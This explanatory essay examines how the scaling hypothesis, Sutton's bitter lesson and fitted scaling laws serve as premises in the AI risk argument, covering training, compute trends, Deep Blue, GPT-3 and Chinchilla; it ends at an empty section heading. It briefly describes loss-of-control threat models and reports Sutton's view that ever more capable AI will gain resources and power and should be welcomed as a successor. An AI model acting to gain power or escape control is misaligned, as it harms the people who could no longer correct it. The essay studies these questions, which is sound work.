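# The scaling hypothesis and the bitter lesson as premises of the AI risk case

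## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple learning methods, made large enough, produce increasingly general abilities in artificial intelligence (AI). The bitter lesson is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that general methods that use growing amounts of compute (the calculation that goes into training or running an AI system) outperform methods that build in human knowledge. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws this claim from seventy years of AI research. Both claims are about how AI research progresses, but since 2019 many writers have also used them as premises in arguments that AI is dangerous. These writers argue that AI systems capable of very large harm may arrive soon and will be hard to manage, because developers now make systems more capable by applying more compute to general methods rather than by understanding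 how the resulting systems work.

The harm could come by several routes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, covers people who use AI to attack computer systems or to develop biological and chemical weapons. It also covers loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The argument from scaling does not depend on which of these one fears. It runs as follows:

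1. General methods, given more compute, keep producing more capable systems.
2. The compute available to AI developers will keep growing.
3. So systems with dangerous capabilities may arrive soon.
4. Applying more compute to a general method gives developers no understanding of the system that comes out.
5. So the dangerous system, when it arrives, will be opaque to the people who made it.

The two lines that begin with "So" are conclusions that depend on unstated assumptions. Danger soon follows from growing capability only if the dangerous level is within a few years' growth and reaching it requires no new idea. A person could agree that more compute will keep increasing capability and still think the dangerous level is fifty years off. The conclusion that the dangerous system will be opaque follows only if developers are still using this method when the danger comes and nobody has worked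 out by then how the resulting systems work internally.

Imminence is the claim that dangerous AI is likely to arrive soon, and opacity is the claim that developers will not understand the systems they produce. Some writers rely on only one of these claims. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat the fact that engineers grow AI systems rather than craft them as a core source of danger. But *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) points out that they spend little time forecasting when the dangerous systems will appear.

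### How developers train a model

In the 1970s, AI researchers asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and wrote the answers into a diagnostic program as hundreds of if-then rules (Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*). The program lacked any knowledge the doctors could not put into words, but a person could find the rule behind a diagnosis and dispute it.

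A neural network is a very long series of simple arithmetic steps and contains no such rules. Its units, called neurons after the nerve cells that loosely inspired them, are arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a stored number, and adds up the results. It then applies a fixed rule, such as replacing any negative total with zero, and passes on the result. For example, if a neuron receives 2 and 3, and its stored numbers are 0.5 and −1, the products are 1 and −3, the total is −2, and the neuron passes on zero. The stored numbers are the network's parameters, most of which are also called weights. A large language model, a network that reads and writes text, can have hundreds of billions of parameters. As Kraus puts it, nobody can stare at 500 billion numbers and understand what behaviour they encode.

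Training sets the values of a model's parameters, and nobody enters them by hand. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, describe training as a loop: the model makes a prediction, a formula scores it, an algorithm adjusts the parameters, and the loop repeats. In their text example, the model receives the phrase "the cat jumped on the" and must give a probability to every word that might come next (in practice, every word or fragment of a word).

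When a language model predicts the next word of a text, its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that comes next. A new network starts with random parameters, so if its vocabulary has 50,000 words, it gives the right word a probability of about 1 in 50,000. In bits (logarithms to base 2), that is a loss of about 15.6. A probability of 1 in 4 gives a loss of 2, 1 in 2 gives a loss of 1, and certainty gives a loss of 0. A model's overall loss is the average over a great many words, and lower is better. Developers measure it on text that they kept out of training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising.

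Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. For each parameter, the computer works out a slope, which is how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly while all the others stayed where they were. It then moves every parameter a small step against its slope:

new *w* = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *w* is the parameter, *L* is the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the slope and *η* is a step size that the developers choose. If *w* is 0.5, the slope is 0.2 and the step size is 0.01, the new value of *w* is 0.498. After the update, the model gives "table" a slightly higher probability in that place. The loop repeats over trillions of words. Nobody has to label the answers, because the text already contains the next word, and nobody decides what any particular parameter is for.

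Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers then adjust the same parameters further, using examples of good answers or rewards for completing tasks. Many recent models also use extra compute to write out intermediate steps before they answer a question. The report finds that earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs, but that since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from this extra compute at the time of use. "More compute" in the first line of the argument therefore covers more than it did in 2020.

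The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The neuron in the example above used three, two multiplications and an addition. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred trillion trillion. Compute for the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year, and the report calculates that at this pace the runs of 2030 would be roughly 3,000 times larger than today's. It also gives a smaller figure, a 125-fold increase by 2030 without running into hard limits on energy, chips or data. That is three years of fivefold growth, while the 3,000-fold figure assumes five. Lack of money could stop the trend sooner. The biggest runs already cost around $500 million in compute, the next generation may need between $1 billion and $10 billion, and companies might cut back if the revenue does not come.

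### Two meanings of "without insight"

People who describe scaling often say that capability now comes without insight. They can mean that a more capable system takes only a larger training run, with no new idea about how to build or train it. They can also mean that nobody understands the finished system well enough to say which internal computations produce its behaviour.

In the medical program of the 1970s, the researchers' idea of how a doctor diagnoses also explained how the program did it. The ideas that go into a neural network don't explain its behavior in this way. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, lists what developers decide: the basic architecture (the pattern in which the neurons connect), the broad type of data, and the training algorithm. The mechanisms by which the model then does its work "emerge organically from these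 ingredients", he writes, and developers understand them poorly. Research insight goes into the ingredients, so a researcher can have a brilliant idea about any of them and still not know why the model prefers one word to another.

The transformer, the architecture behind most leading models, was a new way for a model to weigh which parts of a text matter most for the word at hand. It brought large improvements in translation and speech recognition, but it did not make the models' workings understandable. Conversely, interpretability, the research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, might one day explain systems that developers built with familiar methods. Amodei wrote in 2025 that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced models, within five to ten years.

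An argument that shifts from one meaning of the word to the other has a problem, because each meaning supports a different conclusion. The claim that dangerous AI is imminent depends on there being no need for further research insight. In that case only chips and money stand between today's systems and a dangerous one, and both can be forecast. The claim that AI systems are opaque depends on a lack of understanding of how they work. If a bigger model trained by last year's recipe does better than its predecessor, that is some evidence that progress can continue without new ideas, but it has no bearing on whether anyone could explain the bigger model. Likewise, the fact that nobody can read a model's weights would not show how many ideas are still missing.

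An exchange on the forum LessWrong, in the thread *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, uses both meanings. The post said that modern AI engineering is about building enormous networks and training them on enormous amounts of data, "not about comprehending minds". One commenter objected that this treats parameters, compute and data as bulk commodities whose details do not matter to the builders. Another answered that this was mostly true so far of the most capable systems, and that AI developers can proceed without a detailed understanding far more easily than the Wright brothers could. A further reply said that the field cannot predict or explain, elegantly or not, how particular systems do what they do, and so resembles ancient cookery and medicine more than modern chemistry. The objection is about research insight and the last reply is about understanding the finished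 systems, so both could be right.

It is also unclear how much weight opacity should carry. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) contrasts engineering from known principles with searching through systems that nobody understands well, and says the difference could be important for safety. But it denies that understanding mechanisms is the fundamental issue, because people might understand an agent's mechanisms on some level and still find it very hard to predict its behavior if it is much more cognitively sophisticated than they are.

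### The bitter lesson, scaling laws and the scaling hypothesis

These three get cited together, sometimes as if they were one claim, and they are claims of different sorts.

The bitter lesson is a generalisation about research methods, based on which approaches won in fields such as chess and speech recognition. It includes no prediction of how capable AI will become or when. It is also not obvious that language models are an example of it. Rogers (2026) quotes Sutton calling this "an interesting question" in September 2025, since the models use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", in the form of the text they learn from.

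A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that gives a model's loss (its prediction error) as a function of its size, data or compute. It is usually a power law, *L* = *a* × *C*ᵏ, where *C* is compute, *a* is a constant and the exponent *k* is negative. If *k* is −0.1, ten times the compute reduces the loss by about a fifth. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite exponents between −0.07 and −0.35 from early experiments on images, language and sound. Such a formula predicts loss but does not predict any ability that people would care about or fear.

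The scaling hypothesis is about general intelligence, and it needs much more than the formula. The pseudonymous writer Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* separates a strong form, in which a scalable architecture is enough and sophisticated behaviour follows from size, from a weak form, in which people must still find the right algorithms piece by piece. The difference matters for imminence, because on the weak form a forecaster has to predict discoveries as well as growth in computing power. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use the same two labels differently. Their "weak" hypothesis is only that loss falls with compute along a power law, and their "strong" one is that new abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls.

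*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), written for policy purposes, is more guarded. It expects scale to remain one of the main influences on what a model can do, and it expects larger versions of today's techniques, and of those already in view, to keep adding many abilities that current systems lack. It concedes that the pace of scaling may be unsustainable, but even then it expects the most capable models to be those that make good use of large amounts of compute. This last claim is a form of the bitter lesson, and it could hold even if a slowdown weakened the scaling hypothesis. Because such claims can fail separately, reports that "scaling has stopped working" are ambiguous. They might mean that loss has left the fitted curve, that loss is still on the curve but abilities have stopped improving, or that abilities are still improving but further progress costs more than anyone wants to pay.

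Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps of the argument. Case histories of AI research bear on the claim that general methods with more compute keep winning. Measurements from training runs of different sizes test a narrower version of that claim, in which "winning" means lower loss. Theories of what trained networks learn bear on whether lower loss must bring general abilities, and tests on unfamiliar problems check whether those abilities reach beyond the training data. The growth of compute depends on chips, energy and investment. Capability trends bear on how soon a dangerous level might arrive and how much warning people would get. The timing also depends on how much of past progress came from compute and how much from new ideas, which several studies have tried to measure. Studies of network internals provide evidence about the claim that the method gives developers no understanding.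 The last step, from an opaque method to an opaque dangerous system, fails if developers can reach the same capabilities by a method that is easier to understand, so comparisons with systems that people have designed for safety are relevant to it.

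## The bitter lesson: evidence from the history of AI research

*The Bitter Lesson* is a short essay that contains no data. Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (methods by which a system learns from trial, error and reward), starts from the falling price of computing. The available compute hardly changes during a single research project, so the obvious way to improve a system is to build in what people already know about the problem. Over a slightly longer period, far more compute becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better. Researchers could in principle do both, but Sutton says that time spent on one approach is not spent on the other, that people get attached to their approach, and that built-in knowledge complicates a system in ways that make extra compute harder to use.

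Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" gives four cases. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with search and self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military research agency, systems with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to hidden Markov models, which estimate from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another. Neural networks later used even less human knowledge and more data. In computer vision, neural networks have replaced programs that researchers wrote to look for edges or simple solid shapes.

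Sutton sees one pattern in all four:

1. Researchers try to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it is satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up compute through search and learning.

The essay ends by calling the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", a claim that links it to the problem of opacity. Sutton says researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, and should build in only the methods that let a system discover such things for itself. Developers who follow this advice know how their system learns but do not decide what it learns. On this view, a system designed to be understandable is one more knowledge-heavy approach that will eventually lose. It may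 still be possible to work out afterwards some of what a system has learned, since something too complicated to write by hand can be partly readable once it exists. But if the contents really are irredeemably complex, reading them will be hard.

### What Deep Blue knew about chess

Chess is a good case to check because the builders of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, published what they put into it.

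A program like Deep Blue looks ahead through moves and replies to some depth and scores each position it reaches, usually in units of a pawn. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. Suppose the machine can play A or B. After A, the opponent can reach positions worth +3 or −2 to the machine, and after B, positions worth +1 or 0. The opponent will choose the lower number each time, so A is worth −2, B is worth 0, and the machine plays B. The looking ahead is called search, and the scores come from an evaluation function, which contains most of the chess knowledge.

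Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe the machine's search and its evaluation function. The 1997 machine had 480 purpose-built chips and averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches. Its evaluation function recognised over 8,000 features of a position, such as pawn structure and king safety. An earlier version, which had about 6,400 features and searched 50 to 100 million positions a second, lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. After that defeat the team decided the search was acceptable and spent the vast majority of their time on the evaluation function. They added many of the new features to fix specific problems seen in the 1996 games or in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

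Hsu, who designed the chip, gives the same account in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999). He writes that speed alone apparently did not suffice in 1996, because Kasparov found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two games easily. More software work could have made the 1997 machine two to four times faster, but the team worked on adding chess knowledge instead. The slides for his talk *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* include the aim of putting every evaluation term from chess books on the chip. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer who replied to Sutton's essay, describes one such term. A rook normally gets little credit for a column that a pawn blocks, but Deep Blue gave it about half the full credit if the pawn was in a position to capture an enemy pawn. According to the team, this was critically important in the second game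 of the 1997 match. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid, a triumph of expert knowledge as well as of search.

So the chess case is less clear-cut than the essay suggests. The machine that won had both more speed and more knowledge than the machine that lost, so the match can't show how much each contributed. Speed and knowledge also didn't compete in the way Sutton describes. In an ordinary program, every extra feature takes time to compute and slows the search, but Campbell and colleagues explain that their chip evaluated a position in a fixed time however many features it used, so better hardware made room for more knowledge.

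Hsu does support Sutton on the longer history of computer chess. The first chess programmers tried to copy human thinking, and from the late 1970s those who emphasised hardware speed did better. But chess knowledge, in the form of thousands of scored features, was still helping in 1997.

AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned first from records of human games, then from playing itself, and became superhuman at Go. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from self-play alone, without features designed by hand, and became stronger than AlphaGo. Nielsen accepts this as evidence for Sutton's bitter lesson. He also guesses, though he says he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue if someone had tried it in 1997.

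In September 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that AlphaGo was in some sense a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, an earlier backgammon program, with one further innovation in how it searched. That makes it a very good example of the lesson, since a known method needed more compute. However, the resulting systems were narrow. Patel raised the philosopher Toby Ord's point that DeepMind had to train MuZero, a later program in the series, separately for each game. Sutton replied that its designers had never aimed for one agent that could play everything. That may be right, but it means the game cases are evidence that general methods win specific contests, while the scaling hypothesis makes a much larger claim about general ability.

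### How much four cases can prove

Sutton chose his cases because they were prominent examples of the lesson. He did not count the fields where built-in knowledge still wins, or the projects that used enormous compute and failed. Nielsen supplies some of the missing cases. Nobody uses deep learning to build an operating system or a pocket calculator. In integer factorisation (splitting a large whole number into its factors), better algorithms based on human understanding have brought far more progress than faster chips. Nielsen argues that dismissing these examples as not being AI problems defines AI as whatever human understanding is bad at, which guarantees that human understanding loses.

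He also quotes two researchers who use machine learning in physics. Kyle Cranmer says that in lattice field theory, which calculates the behaviour of particles on a grid, ordinary deep learning is close to hopeless until people build in the symmetries of the physics. Danilo Rezende, of DeepMind, thinks the lesson applies more where knowledge of the subject is weak or hard to express mathematically. If Rezende is right, the lesson is a poor guide to parts of science but a fairly good one to language and everyday reasoning, where nobody has managed to write down the rules. Arguments about AI risk mostly rely on the lesson for language and everyday reasoning, so this restriction weakens them less than it would if they relied on it for science.

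The lack of dates is a more serious problem for the AI risk case. Sutton says that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, and Nielsen asks whether that means in 5 years, 20 or 100. The essay's account of speech recognition also makes timing harder to predict, because progress came when massive compute was available and researchers had found a way to use it. Finding that way took research insight, which nobody can forecast from the price of chips.

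Others had put dates on a similar argument well before 2019. In the 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing power would match the human brain, extrapolated the fall in hardware prices, and predicted that cheap machines would have that power in the 2020s. His forecast was about hardware, so it gives a date for human-level AI only if one assumes that the right methods will be ready when the hardware is. The history of chess and Go somewhat supports this assumption, though with delays that differ by decades.

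Sutton attributes the pattern to the exponentially falling cost of computation, which may not continue. Within a week of the essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, was slowing. He wrote that some chip designers saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip going from one year to twenty. Nielsen expected a gradual decline, with compute per unit of cost still improving by perhaps a factor of a million over the next few decades. He also expected organisations to start paying many millions of dollars for a training run, and they have since paid far more than that. Part of the recent growth in compute therefore comes from bigger budgets rather than cheaper computation, and budgets can stop growing for reasons unrelated to chips. Sutton told Patel that the lesson was an empirical observation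 about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70.

### Ingenuity that moves elsewhere

In *A Better Lesson*, Brooks mainly objects that AI still depends on human ingenuity. Convolutional networks, the great success of image recognition at the time, slide the same small filter across every part of a picture. People designed them that way because an object can appear anywhere in the frame, and a network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more compute. Networks that lack such knowledge make odd mistakes. Brooks mentions one that mistook a stop sign with some pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which he says no person would do because people know that stop signs are red. Developers can fix this with more training images, but people have to collect and label them, and he calls it "sleight of hand" to say that the human work has gone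 away. People also still design the network, the training procedure and the special chips.

Sutton had conceded part of this in advance, since he wrote that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances. The disagreement is about whether such built-in structure is minor or central. Walton (2025), in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, a dissertation on efficient networks, compares convolution with attention, the mechanism at the centre of the transformer. Convolution assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, which is usually true but false for a QR code. Attention lets every part of the input relate to every other part, but takes more computation. The field has moved from convolution towards attention, as Sutton would predict. But attention is also a particular formula that somebody had to invent, and Walton argues that scale can't explain all the progress because many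 smaller, later models outperform larger, older ones. He thinks Sutton's readers turned a preference for flexible methods into the slogan that scale is all you need. Several studies have tried to measure how much of the progress came from new designs such as attention.

The ingenuity Brooks describes is research insight, so his objection weakens the argument that advanced AI is imminent much more than the argument that AI systems are opaque. A researcher can know that a network slides the same filters over the whole picture without knowing what those filters have learned to detect.

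### Are language models an example of the lesson?

People who use the bitter lesson in arguments about AI risk usually have language models in mind. Sutton is not convinced that the lesson covers them, since their knowledge comes from human text. He told Patel that this supply will run out once models have used what is on the internet. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be "another instance of the bitter lesson". In terms of his four steps, language models are now at the stage where built-in knowledge helps and feels good, before the plateau.

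Sutton's reason is that a system that learns from experience acts, sees what happens and adjusts, while a language model in pretraining learns what a person would write next. Once the model is in use, a surprising reply from a user does not change its parameters. Patel objected that predicting the next word and then correcting the error is this kind of learning. Sutton answered that the next word is the model's own action, not the world's response to it. Patel also asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience later. Sutton said that something like this had been possible in every past case, and in practice it had always turned out badly. He speculated that this is because people get locked into the human-knowledge approach.

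Patel replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, arguing that imitation and learning from reward are not opposites. He describes pretraining as reinforcement learning with one-word episodes, in which a language model is rewarded according to how well it predicts the next word. Reinforcement learning has since produced models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He thinks no one could have trained those models from scratch, because a model must get some answers right before reward can teach it anything, and human text gives it that start. He borrows a comparison between human text and fossil fuels, which will run out but carried civilisation from water wheels to solar panels. He cites AlphaGo as a precedent because it learned from human games and still became superhuman.

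The AlphaGo example strongly supports the point that matters for risk, which is that a dangerous system can come from a method that is good enough without being the best possible. AlphaGo was good enough before AlphaZero beat it. The example is a weaker guide to tasks where success is harder to check. Go has a clear winner, an olympiad problem has a checkable answer, and a program either runs or doesn't. Sutton made this distinction himself when he told Patel that mathematics is like planning, while facts about the empirical world have to be learned from consequences. Neither of them has evidence on whether starting from human text works as well where feedback is slow or ambiguous, as in running a company. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel accepts that language models don't learn continually, need far too much data, and depend on human data that will run out. He also says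 that if they reach human-level ability first, the systems they build next will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

The lesson supports conflicting predictions about language models. If Patel is right, developers can keep applying compute to the models they have, and the history of AI gives some reason to expect this to work. If Sutton is right, the same history implies that current models will stall and that dangerous systems will have to wait for a good way of learning from experience at scale. Sutton thinks the basic methods exist, but he also told Patel that the field has no good methods for transferring what a system learns in one situation to another. Trends in compute cannot be used to predict when someone will find such methods. In practice the two views are closer than they sound, because post-training already includes learning from reward, although Patel notes that people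 still build the exercises.

The premise that AI systems are opaque is more secure, because it holds under either view. A system that learned from its own experience would also store its knowledge in parameters that nobody wrote. It might be harder to interpret than a language model, since its training would do less to organise its knowledge around human concepts. It would also keep changing after release, so a study of its internals could go out of date.

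### Sutton on being succeeded

Sutton does not share the alarm of the people who cite him. He told Patel that succession to digital intelligence, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable because humanity has no unified view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. Someone who fears AI could accept all four points, and Patel did. Sutton grants that some possible outcomes are bad, but he encourages people to think positively about succession and says we can choose whether to see the new systems as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by.

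He also described the coming systems as "designed intelligence, intelligence that we do understand how it works", in contrast to children, whom people can make without understanding them. This is nearly the opposite of the opacity claim, and it is in tension with his essay, which says the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to build in. Most likely he means that we understand how a system learns, whereas the risk argument is about what a particular system has learned and what it will do as a result. When Patel raised the worry about giving power so quickly to entities that people don't fully understand, Sutton replied that most people have never had much say over who controls nuclear weapons or governments, and that he thinks the present state of the world is bad enough to be open to change.

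## Scaling laws: evidence from training runs of different sizes

Scaling laws come from controlled measurements, unlike the case histories behind the bitter lesson. They also concern a narrower claim, that the loss of a given kind of model falls by a predictable amount as its parameters, data and compute increase.

To measure a scaling law, researchers train one kind of model from scratch many times, changing its size, the amount of training data or the compute. They measure each finished model's loss on the same held-out data and plot the results on logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. If the points lie on a line, researchers can extend it to predict the loss of a larger run before paying for it, then do the run to check the prediction.

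### The first curves

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu trained models on different amounts of data for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They took random subsets of each training set, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the model size that did best on each subset. The experiments took roughly 50 years of computing time on graphics chips.

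In every field, error fell as a power law as the training data grew, but at very different rates. For language models that predict the next word, the exponent was −0.0656, so doubling the text cut the loss by about 4%. For image classification it was −0.309, so doubling the number of pictures cut the error by about 19%. At those rates, halving the image error takes about nine times the pictures, and halving the language models' loss takes nearly 40,000 times the text. Earlier theory had predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1 and could not explain such slow improvement.

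Two quite different network designs had almost exactly the same slope on word prediction. A better design or training procedure generally moved the whole line down without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues concluded that new designs depend on "unreliable epiphany", and that adding data and compute is a lower-risk way to improve. Their conclusion, published more than a year before Sutton's essay, is a modest version of the premise that progress can continue without new research insight.

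They also described where the line should end. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, their image models did no better than chance. With enough data, error must stop falling because some answers are mislabelled or unpredictable, but they reached that limit only on toy problems. When their largest language runs drifted off the line, they suspected their own settings, and better tuning closed much of the gap. Suspecting the settings first is sensible engineering, but it makes a real bend in the line hard to recognise.

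In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) at the AI company OpenAI trained four transformers of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the largest of which is GPT-2. All four learned from the same 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Loss on the training text and on held-out text fell together as the models grew, and even the largest model had not learned all it could from the data.

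Radford and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model trained only to predict text would pick up other tasks. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, about five times as many as the smallest model. It also translated some French into English, although the researchers had tried to remove non-English pages from its training data and had left only about 10 megabytes of French. They judged its performance "still far from use-able". They saw the same trend as Hestness and colleagues continue past a billion parameters, though their data were much noisier.

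### Kaplan's formulas

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, varied far more. Their transformers ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads, about 1.4 to a word in their data. They fitted three laws:

- With plentiful data, *L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076, where *N* is the number of parameters.
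- With a large enough model, *L* = (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095, where *D* is the number of tokens.
- With compute divided in the best way between the two, *L* = (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050, where *C* is compute in petaflop/s-days.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports that doubling a model's parameters cuts its loss by about 5%. The shape of the network hardly mattered, and one with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers. The models trained only on web pages, but as they grew, their loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with their loss on web pages. The paper measures training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

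Kaplan and colleagues compare their scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules. Similarly, a developer can forecast a model's loss while the model itself remains opaque. Kaplan and colleagues admit that they have no solid theory for any of the laws, which makes it hard to tell when the laws can be trusted.

The laws also implied a way to divide compute between model size and training text. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so for a fixed amount of compute, a larger model means less text. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text.

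This advice leads to a contradiction, because if text grows that slowly, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this happens at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of about 1.7, although they warned that the location is uncertain by a factor of ten either way. They concluded that the laws must break down by that point. They also conjectured that 1.7 might be close to the unpredictability of language, in which case no model could do much better.

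### GPT-3 and its formula

Four months later, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether the power law held with more compute in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, each on 300 billion tokens. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which agrees with 6 × *N* × *D*. Over two more orders of magnitude of compute, they saw "only a slight (if any) departure from the power-law".

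The LAMBADA test asks a model to supply the last word of a passage. Of two models that had held the record shortly before GPT-3, one was twice the size of the other but only 1.5 percentage points more accurate. Critics took this as a sign that making models even larger was the wrong path. GPT-3 then beat the record by 8 points with no examples in its prompt, and by 18 points with a few worked examples.

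*The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern's essay of the same year, works from the line that Brown and colleagues fitted:

*L* = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

At *C* = 3,640, *C* raised to its exponent is about 0.675 and the loss is 1.73. With a thousand times more compute, the loss falls to 1.24. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 10.5%, so halving it would take nearly two million times the compute.

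*The Scaling Hypothesis* also claims that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. These two numbers are almost certainly in different units. Gwern gets the first by taking the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, which gives 3.32 bits. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely tokens. Kaplan and colleagues measure loss with the natural logarithm, which makes a perplexity of 10 equal to 2.30 nats.

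The loss of 1.73 from the GPT-3 formula appears to be in nats. Kaplan's compute law gives 1.76 nats at GPT-3's compute, and Brown and colleagues present their curve as a continuation of Kaplan's. If 1.73 were in bits, it would equal 1.20 nats, about a third below that trend. Kaplan's size law gives 2.30 nats for a model as large as GPT-2, so the loss fell from about 2.30 to 1.73, or roughly a quarter. This comparison is approximate because the two models were measured on different mixtures of text.

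The correction arguably helps Gwern's case. He asked what another 30% fall in loss would bring, if a 50% fall had brought GPT-3's new abilities. In consistent units, those abilities came with a fall of about 25%, and a thousandfold increase in compute would bring a further fall of about the same size, 28%. The correction does not settle whether abilities follow loss in this way.

### The Chinchilla correction

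*Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. On many test texts, the losses of its smaller relatives, which had from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, lay roughly on a straight line, and Gopher's loss was noticeably above it. The paper suggests that either Gopher was under-trained or the trend itself bends at that scale.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found strong evidence that large language models were being trained on too little text for their size. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, to find the best model size for each compute budget. They concluded that as compute increases, model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same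 compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model on a large range of tasks.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the difference between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results to Kaplan and colleagues extrapolating from early in training, before the models had converged, which biased their result towards large models trained briefly. The gap between the two rules widens with scale. With a hundred times the compute, a developer following Kaplan's rule would build a model 29 times larger and train it on 3.5 times as much text. Under Hoffmann's rule, the developer would increase both tenfold, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

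| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | about 210 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 2.46 trillion | about 350 |

The last two rows use figures from *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), which finds that developers of recent models go far beyond Hoffmann's ratio. One likely reason is that a smaller model costs less to run, so a developer with many users may accept a less efficient training run to get one. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups also found roughly equal growth to be best, though one found that the ideal ratio is lower for higher-quality text.

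Kaplan predicted that scaling would run into a limit at a loss of 1.7 only because his recipe increased the amount of training text so slowly. Hoffmann's rule increases it faster, which removes the basis for that prediction and suggests that the limit at 1.7 was partly a product of the recipe.

In May 2022 Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that "the curves have not bent", and predicted that parameter counts would stop growing while developers caught up on training. But Gopher's curves had bent five months earlier, and it took a new finding about how to train models to straighten them. Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same compute, which counts against the idea that progress needs only more compute. But the finding came from training and measuring hundreds of models, so more compute makes such findings easier to get.

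### How far the line runs, and what a loss is worth

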